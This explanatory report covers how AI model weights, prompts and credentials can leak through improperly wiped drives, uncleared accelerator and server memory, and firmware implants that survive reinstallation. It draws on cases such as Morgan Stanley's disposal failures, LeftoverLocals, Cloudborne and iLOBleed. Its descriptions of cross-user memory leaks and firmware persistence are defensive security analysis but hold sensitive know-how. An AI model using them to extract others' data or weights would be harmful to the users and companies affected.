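Morgan Stanley had several chances to notice that the wiping had stopped. The database stopped receiving entries, but nobody at Morgan Stanley was watching it. The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it confirmed only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The movers forwarded these as certificates of destruction, and Morgan Stanley did not read them. It kept paying for the wiping, and in May 2017 it lowered its risk rating for the movers from moderate to low.

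Five months later, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say he had bought some drives in an online auction and could see the firm's data. The firm bought them back. In 2021 it obtained another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives are still missing. The firm notified about 15 million customers.

Morgan Stanley also lost track of small servers from its branch offices, which kept fragments of recently opened documents. It retired about 500 of them in 2019, and when it checked its records, it could not find 42 devices, including some it had retired earlier. The servers had built-in encryption, but the firm did not turn it on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software caused it to encrypt only new data, so files already on the drives stayed readable unless they were overwritten.

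Three sets of regulators imposed penalties, which came to $101.5 million in total:

| Regulator | Date | Penalty | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | October 2020 | $60 million | Poor oversight of contractors and no proper inventory of the data on the hardware |
| SEC | September 2022 | $35 million | No adequate written rules for protecting customer data, and careless disposal |
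| Attorneys general of six states | November 2023 | $6.5 million | Weak control of contractors and hardware inventories |

The bank regulator's announcement, OCC (2020), adds that similar failures in managing contractors occurred in 2019. The states concluded that proper contractor controls and inventories could have prevented both incidents, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $6.5 Million Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023). Their settlement requires the firm to track the location of all hardware that holds personal information, using automated tools and a manual process.

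Even when a contractor did destroy drives, confirming it could be difficult. In early 2017 the same movers supplied a certificate for 61 servers in New Jersey. Morgan Stanley required a certificate listing each of the 244 drives inside them, so it asked for a new one, but the serial numbers on the new certificate did not match its records. According to the SEC, each drive carried more than one serial number, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so nobody could check them directly. Morgan Stanley eventually matched the numbers with help from the manufacturers.

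### How much of a model is on one drive?

The 13 drives in the Morgan Stanley case each held, on average, more than 10,000 pieces of personal information, and a criminal could use any one piece without the rest. A model's weights, however, are useful only together.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, shows the sizes involved. Its weights take 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint from training would be much larger. At about 13 bytes per parameter, the ratio implied by MLCommons's figures for an 8-billion-parameter model, it comes to roughly 920 GB. An adapter, on the other hand, is tiny. This is a small set of extra numbers that adjusts an existing model for a particular job, and in the common design known as LoRA, each matrix it adjusts needs

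extra numbers = rank × (inputs + outputs)

where the rank is a setting that the developer chooses. Take a rank of 16, and suppose the adapter adjusts two matrices in each of the model's 80 layers, one with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs and the other with 8,192 inputs and 1,024 outputs. That gives 16 × (16,384 + 9,216) × 80, or about 33 million numbers. At two bytes each, the file is 66 MB, some 2,100 times smaller than the weights.

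| Llama-3-70B | Size | Share of a 3.84 TB drive | Part on each drive if spread evenly over eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | about 920 GB | 24% | 115 GB |
| Weights | 140 GB | 3.6% | 17.5 GB |
| Adapter | 66 MB | 0.002% | 8 MB |

All three would fit on a single data drive. Only the largest files have to be split across drives, such as the 15 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, which needs at least four such drives. Storage systems usually split smaller files too, for speed, by cutting them into short pieces and writing the pieces to each drive in turn. This is called striping. Someone with one drive from a striped set of eight would have about an eighth of every layer and probably no complete layer. The fragment could not run as a model, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

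A fragment of a training checkpoint would contain fewer model weights than its size suggests, because most of it would be optimizer state, which is useful for continuing training but not for running the model.

Estimates of how useful a partial set of weights would be to a thief are largely guesswork. If a thief recovered only an eighth of the weights, rebuilding the rest would probably cost nearly as much as training a new model. A thief with nine tenths of them and enough computing power might repair the copy with a modest amount of further training, because language models tolerate some damage. Developers routinely shrink models by removing or rounding weights. Fragments also contain other data, such as file names and configuration files, that might reveal how a company designed its model.

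Striping is only a partial defence. The SEC notes that reading data from one of Morgan Stanley's arrays requires most of its drives, working and in the right order, so the firm's rules advised against transporting several drives from one array together without secure transport. But the movers took the arrays away with the drives still in their shelves, and the next buyer resold them that way. An AI company that sells a complete server with its data drives in place would make the same mistake.

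Many copies are never striped. The bug-fixing agent in the earlier example kept all of Kimi K2 Thinking in a home directory on the system drive. At 554 GB, the model takes up less than a third of a 1.92 TB drive, and if the server keeps identical copies on its two system drives, as many servers do, either drive holds the whole model. Adapters are even easier to move, and people copy them to laptops and USB sticks. If the underlying model is public, the adapter is the only part a company has to keep secret, because a thief who finds the 66 MB file can download the other 140 GB.

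### Physics, drive software and skipped steps

Only the stale copies result from the physics of flash. Because of them, an operator cannot reliably remove one checkpoint from a drive that stays in use, unless the company encrypted it with a key used only for that checkpoint and can destroy every copy of the key. Physics does not prevent clearing a whole drive, since block erase also works on the spare areas.

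Faulty drive software explains why the drive that reported a successful erase had erased nothing, why the passwords failed to protect data, and why the Solidigm defects occurred. These failures are the hardest for an owner to notice, and without public tests, it is impossible to estimate how common they are in 2026. Firmware updates and sample testing reduce the risk.

Most of the known leaks, including nearly all of Morgan Stanley's, happened because people skipped procedure. In Poughkeepsie, nobody sent the erase command, so even a perfect one would not have helped. An AI company is also most likely to lose a complete model this way, because an unerased drive still has its files in order and named, whereas stale pages are scattered and incomplete.

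Encrypting data before it reaches the drive, with the key stored elsewhere, protects against all of these failures. If a contractor sold a drive without wiping it, the buyer couldn't read the data. But the company has to turn encryption on before it writes the first checkpoint, and check that it works. Morgan Stanley's branch servers, for example, had an encryption feature for years before anyone turned it on.

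## Does anything remain in memory when an accelerator is reused?

Disk encryption does not protect the copy of a model that is in use. An accelerator reads the weights at every step, so they normally stay unencrypted in its memory while the service runs. That memory should be cleared before the next user's job starts, but researchers have more than once found data left in it. On recent hardware they have recovered fragments of models and a good deal of users' text. Nobody appears to have published the recovery of a whole large model from a reused data-centre accelerator.

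### Memory that fades and memory that nobody cleared

A server's main memory and the large memory on an accelerator are both DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a controller must refresh every cell many times a second. AI accelerators use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), a study of HBM's second generation, gives 32 milliseconds as a typical interval between refreshes. When the power goes off, refreshing stops and the contents fade. The data left during this fading is the physical kind of remanence, and it disappears by itself given enough time.

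Data can also stay in memory because no software cleared it. When a program ends, the system marks its memory as free, but the old values remain until something overwrites them. While the power is on, the controller usually refreshes free memory along with the rest, so the old values can last as long as the machine runs. If the next program receives that memory uncleared, it can read them.

Operating systems normally clear main memory before giving it to another program. On an accelerator, the manufacturer's driver (the software that controls the device) has to clear the memory.

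Data in an accelerator's memory fades when the power is off, but an accelerator on a shared cluster stays powered between jobs, so fading does not clear its memory. Fading matters when someone unplugs a machine and moves it or its parts elsewhere.

### How long memory lasts without power

In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured how quickly memory loses data without refreshing, using six computers dating from 1999 to 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random pattern, stopped refreshing it for varying lengths of time, and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures, the machine that lost its data fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, while the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. Few bits changed in the first seconds, then most decayed quickly.

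Memory leaks charge much more slowly when it is cold. At −50 °C, 99.9% of the memory's bits were still correct after a minute without power. In one module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour, only 0.17% of the bits checked were wrong. When power returns, refreshing resumes and preserves the remaining data.

Encryption keys are easier to recover from partly decayed memory than weights are. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key in seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed, because encryption software also keeps values calculated from the key in memory. Weights have no such redundancy. If 1% of the bits were wrong, about 15% of 16-bit weights would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and a single wrong bit can change a weight enormously. But if a company encrypts its drives in software, the key is in main memory while the server runs, and someone who recovers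 it could then read the weights from the drives.

These measurements come from memory that data centres no longer use. The newer machines in the 2008 tests tended to lose data faster, but Halderman and colleagues were cautious about extending that trend to later memory, because manufacturers also want memory that needs less refreshing and so uses less power. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) confirms that most cells hold their data for much longer than the refresh interval, but relies on the 2008 work for how much survives in a cooled chip without power. On one programmable accelerator card in a research cloud, usable data lasted for well over twenty minutes without refreshing, and the next user could read it. That card presumably still had power, so the case isn't directly comparable, but it is a reason not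 to assume that newer memory loses data within seconds.

No one seems to have published measurements of how long the HBM on current AI accelerators retains data after power-off. Because manufacturers build HBM into the same package as the processor, a thief can't simply pull out a module and plug it into another computer, which was the strongest attack that Halderman and colleagues demonstrated.

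Restarting a server is less certain to erase its memory than switching it off, because the memory may lose power only briefly or not at all. On the ordinary PCs in the 2008 study, starting up overwrote only a few megabytes. Many servers are more likely to clear their memory because it is error-correcting and must start from a known state. In the study, the start-up firmware on machines with this kind of memory cleared it, and users could not turn this off.

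### CUDA Leaks and the cost of clearing

The earliest of the accelerator studies tested two NVIDIA cards, one for scientific computing and one for consumers. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013), in *CUDA Leaks*, ran pairs of programs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and checked whether one could read the other's data. The answer depended on the type of memory:

| Type of memory | What it does | What the second program could read |
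|---|---|---|
| Main accelerator memory | Holds the bulk of the data, several gigabytes at the time | Everything, after the first program had ended |
| On-chip shared memory | Gives each processor a small, fast working area | Everything, but only while the first program was still open |
| Registers | Hold the numbers in use at that moment | Part of the first program's main-memory data, even while it was running (consumer card only) |

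NVIDIA's software already cleared one kind of on-chip memory when a program ended, but it did not clear the main memory, where a language model's weights would be. In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to recover data from a program that encrypted text on the accelerator. They recovered the text or part of the key in 30% of attempts on the consumer card and 12% on the other card.

Di Pietro and colleagues argued that the GPU driver had taken over the job of keeping programs apart from the operating system, but had received far less scrutiny. The driver was also closed-source, so outsiders could test it only by observing its behavior. They suspected that manufacturers left memory uncleared to save time.

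The time needed to clear memory was an obstacle then. *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) cites a reset time of 0.22 milliseconds for the on-chip memory of the same consumer card, but 20 seconds for its 2 GB of main memory and up to 80 seconds for some other machines. The paper proposes clearing only the parts of memory that hold the most information. In a test on rendered documents, erasing a fifth of the memory pages cut a text-recovery score from 80 out of 100 to under 10. This method would work poorly for model weights because almost every part of them is dense with information.

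The argument that clearing memory takes too long is much weaker now. Clearing 2 GB in 20 seconds is only 100 MB a second, far below the speed of the card's memory, so the clearing method was probably slow. Current data-centre accelerators can write terabytes a second. Filling all 288 GB on one of the DGX B300's accelerators with zeros should take well under a second, a short delay between jobs that each run for minutes or hours.

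### LeftoverLocals

Eleven years later, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found a similar problem in other manufacturers' on-chip memory, which they call local memory. They tested 11 devices from seven makers, including phones, laptops and graphics cards. One program filled the local memory with a known value, and a second program checked whether the value was still there. The table shows the situation in early 2024.

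| Maker | Result of the tests | Response or later finding |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | Still affected, and working on fixes |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak | Google found leaks on other Imagination devices; a fix followed in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak | Confirmed that its devices were not affected |
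| Arm | Some unexplained values | Arm said they did not come from another program |
| Intel | No leak | No reply |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that NVIDIA escaped because earlier researchers had already exposed leaks in its products.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, the second program could read about 5.5 MB each time the accelerator ran a piece of work. A language model runs many such pieces to answer a query, and with a 7-billion-parameter model the leak totaled 181 MB per query. The researchers used this data to reconstruct the model's answers to another user, with only occasional missing, repeated or wrong words. The leak crossed container boundaries, so giving each user a separate container would not have stopped it.

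The demonstration took place under favorable conditions. The researchers replaced one routine in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, with a more conventional one they wrote. They also needed a model with publicly available weights, because they worked out its answers by combining those weights with the leaked values. The spying program had to run on the same accelerator at the same time as the victim's program. Someone who received the accelerator an hour later would find at most the last few megabytes that had passed through its on-chip memory.

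At first, it was unclear how far this affected data centres. The CERT Coordination Center, which handled the disclosure, quoted Sorensen's view that many data-centre systems might be vulnerable. The paper is more cautious, saying that large cloud companies were unlikely to let several customers share one accelerator, except through technology that divides it physically, but that the lack of public detail made this impossible to confirm.

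AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, shows that the company's data-centre products needed a fix. It lists software updates for accelerators from the MI210 to the MI300X. The updates add an operating mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears leftover data between them. The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD warns that it will slow down accelerators that would otherwise run several programs at once. Accelerators that already run one job at a time should slow down much less, since only the clearing takes extra time. Their operators therefore have little reason to leave the mode off.

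Leftover data can be exposed if another program runs before memory is cleared. Before the disclosure, an open-source driver for AMD cards already wiped on-chip memory after each piece of work, but it did so as a separate task, and another user's program could run in between. In the newer mode, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, programs take turns, and the cleaning of on-chip memory and registers finishes before any new task starts. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same type of mode against a related flaw that could reveal leftover image data in registers.

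None of this clears the main accelerator memory, which needed a separate fix. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, describes Linux drivers that let one program read what another had left in GPU memory, essentially the same flaw that Di Pietro and colleagues found in NVIDIA GPUs in 2013. Linux has included a fix since kernel version 6.10. The flaw affected AMD's consumer and workstation cards, but AMD lists the Instinct accelerators that a data centre would use for AI, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as not affected.

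### Prompts left in the server's own memory

Even a perfect wipe of the accelerator would not clear text from the rest of the machine. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (September 2026) examined programs that people use to run language models on their own computers. They put a random identifier in each prompt, let the model answer, and searched the server program's main memory for the identifier, which could only have come from that prompt.

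Every prompt the researchers measured left 13 or 14 readable copies in memory after the model finished its answer. They then simulated 12 users taking turns on one server and searched the memory once at the end. They found prompts from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB. With only 12 users, the true share of users whose prompts remain could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%, but even the low end would be bad for a shared service.

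Several steps contributed to this. The server copied each prompt several times as it decoded the web request, put the text into the format the model expects, and prepared it for processing. After using a copy, the server made that memory available for its own reuse without erasing it. The operating system's memory clearing doesn't help here because the memory never leaves the program.

Ibrahim and colleagues then changed the server to erase the KV cache and some of the places where it held prompts. This reduced the copies from 110 to 78 and the amount of text by 69%, to about 3.35 MB. But they could still recover prompts from 11 of 12 users, as before, because it was difficult to find every copy and one is enough to reveal a prompt. The KV-cache part of the fix worked in all 56 places they inspected and changed response times by less than 0.6%.

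Moving some of the work to an accelerator didn't solve the problem either. In a test with the model Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers again searched the computer's main memory:

| When they looked | Marked prompts found |
|---|---|
| After one request | 9 |
| After two more requests | 16 |
| After 10 seconds idle, in a separate measurement | 9 |
| After the server program ended | 0 |

The count of zero is encouraging, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it does not prove the text was physically erased. Their method searched the server program's memory, which it could no longer read once the program ended and the operating system took that memory back. The old text may have stayed in the chips until the system cleared or reused them. This should not affect an ordinary program that starts next, because the operating system clears memory before passing it on. It could matter if someone controls the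 operating system or has physical access to a running machine.

The experiment searched only main memory, so it gives no evidence about what was left on the accelerator. It used small models on one workstation, and only part of each model ran on the accelerator. Large AI companies use different server software, which may leave more or less behind. But a collaborator repeated the tests on a separate research server and got matching results, and most server software has to decode and format prompts in a similar way.

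A user of a shared service can't normally search the server's memory, so the direct danger is from other software on the same machine. But the study also found two ways for one user to learn about another through the service itself. The first was through the llama.cpp server's ability to save and reload a conversation's KV cache. The server checked that a user had a valid key but not that the saved conversation was theirs. In all 200 trials, a second user could load the first user's conversation, and in 126 of them the model then repeated a secret from it. The second way was through response times. Gemma-4-E4B began to answer in 0.3 seconds rather than 3.0 when the server still had the opening of a text in its cache, so a user could tell whether someone had already sent that opening.

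Text also reached the drive, because LM Studio, one of the two desktop programs in the study, logged full prompts by default. The researchers could read them days later. When they turned the setting off, new prompts no longer appeared in the log. They found no such copies from the other program, Ollama.

### Resets, virtual machines and confidential computing

Cloud companies often rent out accelerators through virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. Each customer has a separate operating system, so the provider's software has to clear the accelerator between customers. AMD treats this separately from clearing between programs. The MI300X received its fix for leaks between virtual machines in May 2024, while the older MI210 needed both a new driver and a firmware update, dated June 2025. An operator who had installed only the update for ordinary programs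 might therefore still have had leaks between virtual machines.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the cloud provider, includes an explicit clearing step. On the H100, an operator who turns this mode on or off has to reset the accelerator before the change takes effect. The reset scrubs the memory and returns the registers and on-chip memory to a clean state before the next customer gets the device. The customer's software can also check signed evidence about the accelerator before sending any data.

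Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an independent attempt to work out how the system operates. Public information was scattered and incomplete, and NVIDIA had released source code for only one component, a part of the driver. The researchers modified that component to run experiments and found security weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. They could not access some other components, so they offered reasoned guesses about those. The manufacturer's description therefore remains the main evidence that the reset clears everything.

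Confidential computing also leaves weights unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory (HBM). According to Jain and colleagues, it encrypts data on the way to the accelerator and controls which software may read the memory, but decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Someone who got past the access controls could therefore read them. Jain and colleagues also report that confidential computing slows work by roughly 10 to 20%, and that most AI services run without it.

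There has also been little public testing of ordinary operation. Sorensen and Khlaaf looked at on-chip memory, and their only NVIDIA device was a GeForce RTX 4070, a consumer card. There seems to be no independent published test of whether main memory is clean when a current NVIDIA data-centre accelerator passes from one job to the next. Any large customer could run one at little cost, using only two accounts of its own and a recognizable pattern, without putting anyone else's data at risk.

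### Fragments and whole models

How much of a model a leak can expose depends mostly on which memory leaks. The RX 7900 XT has about 5 MB of on-chip memory, and the weights pass through it in small pieces. Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate that a spy could collect around 80 MB of weights over one full pass through the model. The model they used, with 7 billion parameters at about five bits each, takes up more than 4 GB, so this was less than 2% of it. That was far too little to rebuild the model, but enough to recognize which public model was running by comparing the pieces with public copies, which would not exist for a secret model.

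The 10.8 MB that Ibrahim and colleagues recovered could hold many long text documents. For the bug-fixing agent in the earlier example, leftover memory is much more likely to expose its credentials or a customer's code than its model.

Main accelerator memory is the only place on the device where a whole model could remain. Gemma 4 31B fits on a single accelerator, so a flaw like the one from 2013 could in principle expose its complete weights to the next user. If Kimi K2 Thinking were spread across eight accelerators, each would hold about 69 GB. A single reused accelerator would then contain only part of the model, like one drive from a striped set, but a customer who rented the whole server next would get all eight.

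Any weights left in memory would also be fairly easy to interpret. Jain and colleagues explain that AI software stores weights in large, unbroken blocks in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory can be enough to rebuild the model. Their system, CloakLM, shuffles the blocks so that a raw copy looks jumbled to anyone without the layout. They present it as a way to make theft harder and don't claim that it keeps the weights secret. They consider an attacker who reads the memory while the model is running. Reuse gives an attacker less opportunity, because one successful clearing step between jobs removes everything.

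### Ending a process, resetting and switching off

The three usual steps affect different parts of the machine:

| | End the process | Reset the accelerator | Switch the whole server off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | The system takes it back and normally clears it before another program gets it | No direct effect | Fades, in 2.5 to 35 seconds in the 2008 tests |
| Main accelerator memory | The driver takes it back and should clear it before reuse | Cleared by the H100's confidential-mode reset; other resets vary | Fades, but without published times for current HBM |
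| On-chip memory and registers | Varies by maker; optional on AMD | Cleared by the same H100 reset; other resets vary | Fades, but without published times for current chips |
| Logs and saved caches on drives | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Ending the process that held the data is usually enough between two jobs from the same team. However, a model server may run for weeks and answer thousands of users, and closing one user's conversation frees memory inside the server without ending the process. Restarting the server between groups of users who shouldn't see each other's data is crude, but in the 2026 study it worked better than trying to erase each copy.

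Between customers, an operator should also reset the accelerator, using a reset that the manufacturer explicitly says clears memory. Other resets might only restart the processor after a fault, without clearing memory.

Of the three, switching off clears memory most completely, but it requires disconnecting the cables, because a server's BMC keeps running on standby power after a normal shutdown. A few minutes without power would have been ample for the machines in the 2008 tests at room temperature. Nobody has published figures for HBM, so a longer wait is a sensible precaution. Retired equipment normally sits unplugged for hours or days before it reaches a recycler, so data lingering in memory is a realistic concern mainly when someone steals a running server.

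Any KV caches that the operator has saved as files will, like LM Studio's log, still be there when the power comes back on.

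## Can code in firmware outlast a reinstalled system?

Code in firmware can outlast a reinstalled system, and security companies have found a handful of malicious programs in real attacks that could do this. Reimaging rewrites the system drives, but firmware is stored on separate chips on the main board and inside other components. Those chips have room for a program that takes control of a server, but not for the weights of a large model. There appears to be no public case of an AI system's weights or working state being found in firmware.

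### Why a reinstall misses firmware

A server needs firmware before it can read a drive. At power-on, the main board's firmware starts the processors and memory, looks for an operating system and loads it. On nearly all modern computers, this firmware follows the UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) standard. According to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New UEFI Rootkit* (2022), it is stored in a flash chip on the main board, which makes it hard to inspect or patch. The operating system's installer starts later, as ordinary software, and writes to the drives. If it also erased the chip, the server would not start again.

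The BMC is even more separate, with its own processor, memory, flash and user accounts. *Lights Out*, Moore's talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, explains why the usual repairs can miss code stored there. Reinstalling the operating system writes only to the server's disks, and replacing the disks leaves the BMC's flash in place. Even a firmware upgrade may fail, because the operator relies on the BMC to report which version it is running.

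Another problem is that technicians often use the BMC to reinstall the system. If someone has tampered with the BMC, the operator is relying on a compromised component to clean the server.

Drives, network cards and accelerators also have their own firmware. It controls where a drive stores data in flash, handles a network card's traffic, and starts and manages an accelerator chip. Operators have to update this firmware separately, usually with the manufacturer's tools. An updater may skip any part that already reports the latest version, so running one may not put known-good firmware on every part.

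### The Cloudborne test and IBM's fix

In a 2019 test, Eclypsium changed a bit in the BMC firmware of a server on IBM's SoftLayer cloud, and the change survived a handover. The test is still the best public demonstration that firmware changes can pass from one customer to the next. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne.

Any customer could have made the same change without particular skill. The server had Supermicro hardware that Eclypsium already knew to be vulnerable, and its BMC was running the latest firmware. The change survived because IBM did not reinstall the BMC's firmware between customers. John Loucaides, Eclypsium's vice president of engineering, said in ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn’t Limited to IBM* that companies normally wiped a returned machine "from the operating system level" and should do the same for firmware.

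Eclypsium first wrote to IBM in September 2018. IBM published its response on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium released the research. According to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware*, IBM said it was now reinstalling factory firmware on every BMC, even those that reported being up to date, before passing the server to another customer. It said it was also erasing the BMCs' logs and generating new passwords. Reinstalling regardless of the reported version was the right choice, because Eclypsium's altered firmware differed from the latest version by only one bit, so a version check would not have triggered a reinstall.

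IBM and Eclypsium disagreed about how serious the flaw was. IBM called it "low severity". Tech Monitor quotes its reasons: a BMC has limited processing power and memory, each customer's BMCs were on a separate private network, and IBM had found no sign of malicious use. Eclypsium rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium had the better argument about control of the server, because a BMC can reach the server's files and memory even if its own processor is slow. IBM's point about limited memory is a much better reason to doubt that anyone could keep a large model on a BMC.

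Eclypsium and IBM also disagreed about whether the fix was in place. Eclypsium had seen no change as late as 16 February. On the morning of 26 February, after IBM's announcement, it told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorized access to an IBM machine. That doesn't necessarily mean the new procedure had failed, because IBM had promised to reinstall the firmware before a server's next handover, and this one might not have changed hands yet. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test, so IBM's own statement is the main evidence that the fix worked. Both companies had an interest in the dispute, since Eclypsium sells firmware security and IBM was defending its cloud.

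IBM told TechTarget that this was "a potential industrywide vulnerability for all cloud service providers", and Eclypsium agreed that other providers could have missed it. That is plausible, but Eclypsium published a test of only one provider.

### Implants found in real attacks

Cloudborne was a harmless experiment. An implant is malicious code an attacker has placed in firmware. The best-known public cases fit in a short table.

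| Implant | Reported by | Where it was | What it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Equation group's drive module | Kaspersky, 2015 | Firmware of hard drives | Formatting and reinstallation |
| LoJax | ESET, 2018 | Main board | Reinstallation and a new drive |
| MosaicRegressor | Kaspersky, 2020 | Main board | Deletion of its files from the drive |
| iLOBleed | Amnpardaz, 2021 | BMC of HPE servers | Reinstallation and attempted firmware updates |
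| MoonBounce | Kaspersky, January 2022 | Main board | Formatting and a new drive |
| CosmicStrand | Kaspersky, July 2022 | Main board | Reinstallation and a new drive |

The last column says "could" because researchers generally inferred survival from the code and its location. As far as the public reports show, they did not wipe an infected machine and then check whether the code remained, as Eclypsium did with its changed bit.

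iLOBleed is the closest case to an AI data centre because it infected servers. It takes its name from Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), HPE's version of the BMC. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, found it in attacks on organizations in Iran, and SecurityWeek reported that nobody knew who was behind them. The attacks began in 2020, according to The Hacker News (2021).

When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the implant blocked the update and faked a successful one, with progress messages and a new version number. But HPE had redesigned the iLO's screens in later versions, so a new version number on the old screens could reveal the implant, as The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes.

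The attackers had almost complete control of these servers, but their only known use of it was to erase the disks. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* adds that they did this repeatedly. A company that restored such a server from backups without touching the BMC could therefore have lost everything again.

HPE's support team said that it had patched the flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected, according to a message a customer posted on HPE Community (2022). Eclypsium was less sure, and warned that some iLO 5 systems might be at risk if they accepted a downgrade to older firmware. A fix for the older controllers had existed for about three years when the attacks began. It would have kept the implant out, but on a controller that was already infected, an administrator who tried to install it might have seen only an imitation of the update.

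Among main-board implants, LoJax has the clearest explanation of how it survived a wipe. ESET, a Slovak security company, traced it to Sednit, a Russian state-sponsored group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. According to SecurityWeek, ESET concluded that the group had succeeded at least once in writing a malicious module to a main board's flash. Each time the computer started, the module could put a program on the drive and run it. A freshly reimaged drive would have been clean only until the next start-up, when the code that persisted in flash could reintroduce the program from inside the machine.

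SecurityWeek's *Prolific Chinese APT Caught Using ‘MoonBounce’ UEFI Firmware Implant* attributes MoonBounce to a well-known Chinese group. MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, also lists a main-board implant that the surveillance company Hacking Team developed to keep its remote-access software on some targets' computers.

All four main-board implants in the table attacked Windows computers, while AI servers mostly run Linux. The implants show that the mechanism works in practice, but they are weak evidence about how often AI servers are infected.

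In February 2015, Kaspersky described an espionage group that it named Equation. The group had a module that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from several large manufacturers, including Seagate and Western Digital. Kaspersky found the module on very few machines and thought the group probably saved it for its most valuable targets.

No public report seems to describe a firmware implant found in the wild on an AI accelerator or a server's network card. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have had few opportunities to inspect accelerator firmware.

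### Why so few cases are known

Part of the reason is probably that firmware implants are rare. They are hard to write and often work only on particular hardware, and most attackers can get what they want with ordinary malware. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* gives complexity as the main explanation.

But the known cases also suggest that investigators miss a lot. CosmicStrand had apparently been in use since the end of 2016, more than five years before Kaspersky described it. The Hacking Team implant became public because someone leaked the company's files in 2015. Amnpardaz discovered iLOBleed after the attackers had already decided to wipe the disks, and victims would have had less reason to look for an implant used only for spying. Jones reports in *Researchers uncover 'mysterious' Windows rootkit being actively exploited since 2016* that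 Kaspersky's researchers called the finds evidence of "a blind spot in our industry".

Even the order of discovery is uncertain. Dark Reading's *Researchers Discover Dangerous Firmware-Level Rootkit* called LoJax the first firmware-level rootkit and MoonBounce the third known implant in motherboard flash. Six months later, Dark Reading's article on CosmicStrand said that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had reported a firmware rootkit in 2017, and that Kaspersky believed it was related to CosmicStrand.

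Malware in firmware is hard to detect because antivirus software runs on the operating system, above the firmware, and often has to rely on what a component reports about itself. Loucaides acknowledged that such malware could give a false version number or falsely confirm a new installation, although he thought this was harder to do. iLOBleed did this two years later. Kaspersky found in 2015 that most drives had a function for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so a scanner could not examine it.

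The published count is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is. The rarity of known implants is probably reassuring for an ordinary company, but a leading AI company should be less reassured. Several of those implants belonged to espionage groups that chose their targets carefully, and such groups would be interested in unreleased weights.

### Supermicro's repeated patches

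A BMC should refuse firmware that lacks its manufacturer's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Eclypsium found in 2019 that some BMCs did not check signatures at all. Newer BMCs usually do, but researchers have found mistakes in the checks.

The security company Binarly has followed one such mistake at Supermicro, whose hardware was in the SoftLayer servers and which now builds many AI servers:

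- In January 2025, Supermicro released a patch for a flaw that could let altered firmware pass the check.
- In September 2025, Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that Binarly had found a way around the patch, along with a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.
- In January 2026, Binarly announced two more flaws that allowed an attacker to install malicious firmware.

One of the September flaws also let attackers bypass the root of trust, a separate check of the firmware at start-up. An attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware*. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reported that updates were available and that there was no evidence of attacks.

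An operator who installed the first patch promptly could have spent most of 2025 believing the problem was fixed. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) introduced the third article in the series with the hope that it would be the last. Binarly sells firmware security, so it has an interest in alarming people, but Supermicro's own updates confirm that the September flaws were real.

The main board has had similar trouble. In October 2026, a flaw rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity became public in EDK II, open-source code that nearly all UEFI firmware suppliers use. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, explains that code delivered through the flaw runs only once, but could enable other code to run at every start-up. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google, who discovered the flaw, had planned to disclose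 it in January 2027, but the details came out early when the firmware company AMI published a fix. Many manufacturers and cloud companies now have to adapt and distribute that fix for their own machines, which will take time.

### Exposed controllers in 2026

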